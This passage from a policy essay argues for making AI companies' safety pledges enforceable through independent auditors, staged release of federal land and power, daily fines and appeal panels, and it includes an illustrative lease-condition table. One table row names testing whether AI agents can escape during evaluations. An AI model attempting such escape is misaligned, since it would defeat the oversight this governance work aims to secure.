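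They also need a checker the company does not control. California passed two laws in September 2026 that help with this, SB 813 on certifying independent AI evaluators and AB 1405 on registering AI auditors. A register gives the state a way to exclude auditors who approve everything. It would work better if the regulator, not the lab, chose the auditor.

The type of penalty should suit the type of benefit. A repayment clause like the one in the CHIPS Act suits a grant, but officials do better to release a grid connection in stages, requiring proof of compliance before each new stage. Once a company has the full benefit, officials must act to take it away, and they may be afraid to. With staging, the company gets nothing more until it proves it has complied, even if officials do nothing.

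A penalty can also grow while the breach lasts. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises an earlier bill from Warner that would require labs to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. A lab that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available, or $36.5 million over a year. Unlike a single fine, this gives the company a reason to fix the problem soon, though the amount is still small for a leading lab.

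Equal treatment and a right of appeal protect companies from abuse. A right of appeal can also make enforcement more likely, because officials may be more willing to impose a penalty if an independent panel can quickly correct a mistake. The senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to seek reconsideration. An emergency order could still take effect at once, with the hearing a few days later.

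Congress or a state legislature can then put the successful terms into law, which protects them from the next executive order and extends them to companies that never wanted the benefit. Legislation takes time, though, and California's experience shows that lobbying can weaken a bill. If officials have already tested a condition in contracts, legislators will know what it costs and whether auditors can check it, which makes it harder to dismiss as unworkable.

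### Rewriting one promise

The September accord says that an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether a company's safety controls work. The Energy Department could make this assessment a condition when it leases federal land in stages. The terms in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| | The accord | A lease condition |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The companies that signed | Every company that trains or runs frontier models on the site, through its own lease with the landlord |
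| Choice of auditor | Left to the company | The department picks from a public register, and the auditor has no financial interest in the company |
| What the auditor tests | Whether the controls work | Whether outsiders can steal the weights, and whether agents can escape during tests |
| Deadline | None | Within the 12 months before each new block of power opens |
| Who sees the result | A committee of the board | The board and the department on the same day, and the public in summary within 30 days |
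| If the company fails | No stated penalty | The next block stays closed until the auditor confirms the repair |
| Appeal | None needed | A technical panel decides within 30 days |

Suppose the next block is 800 megawatts, the size of the first one planned at Portsmouth, and the chips are ready. At $7.9 billion per gigawatt a year, a three-month delay would cost about $1.6 billion. If the auditor has an 80% chance of finding a serious failure, and the department then has a 60% chance of keeping the block closed, the expected loss is about $760 million. A company that could save $300 million by neglecting its controls would do better to maintain them, whereas under the accord it would risk only bad publicity by neglecting them.

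A duty written into a signed lease would also outlast a change of president better than Biden's order did, because a new administration could not cancel it just by revoking an order. The administration could still agree to waive the duty, but Congress could guard against that by requiring the term in every lease and making any waiver public.

The condition would still not apply to a lab that built on private land, and the department would lose most of its leverage once the last block had opened. It could keep some by adding a daily charge for unrepaired failures, payable for the rest of the lease. For a 20-year lease, the parties would have to agree on how to update the tests, since an auditor in 2040 will be looking for weaknesses that nobody can list today.
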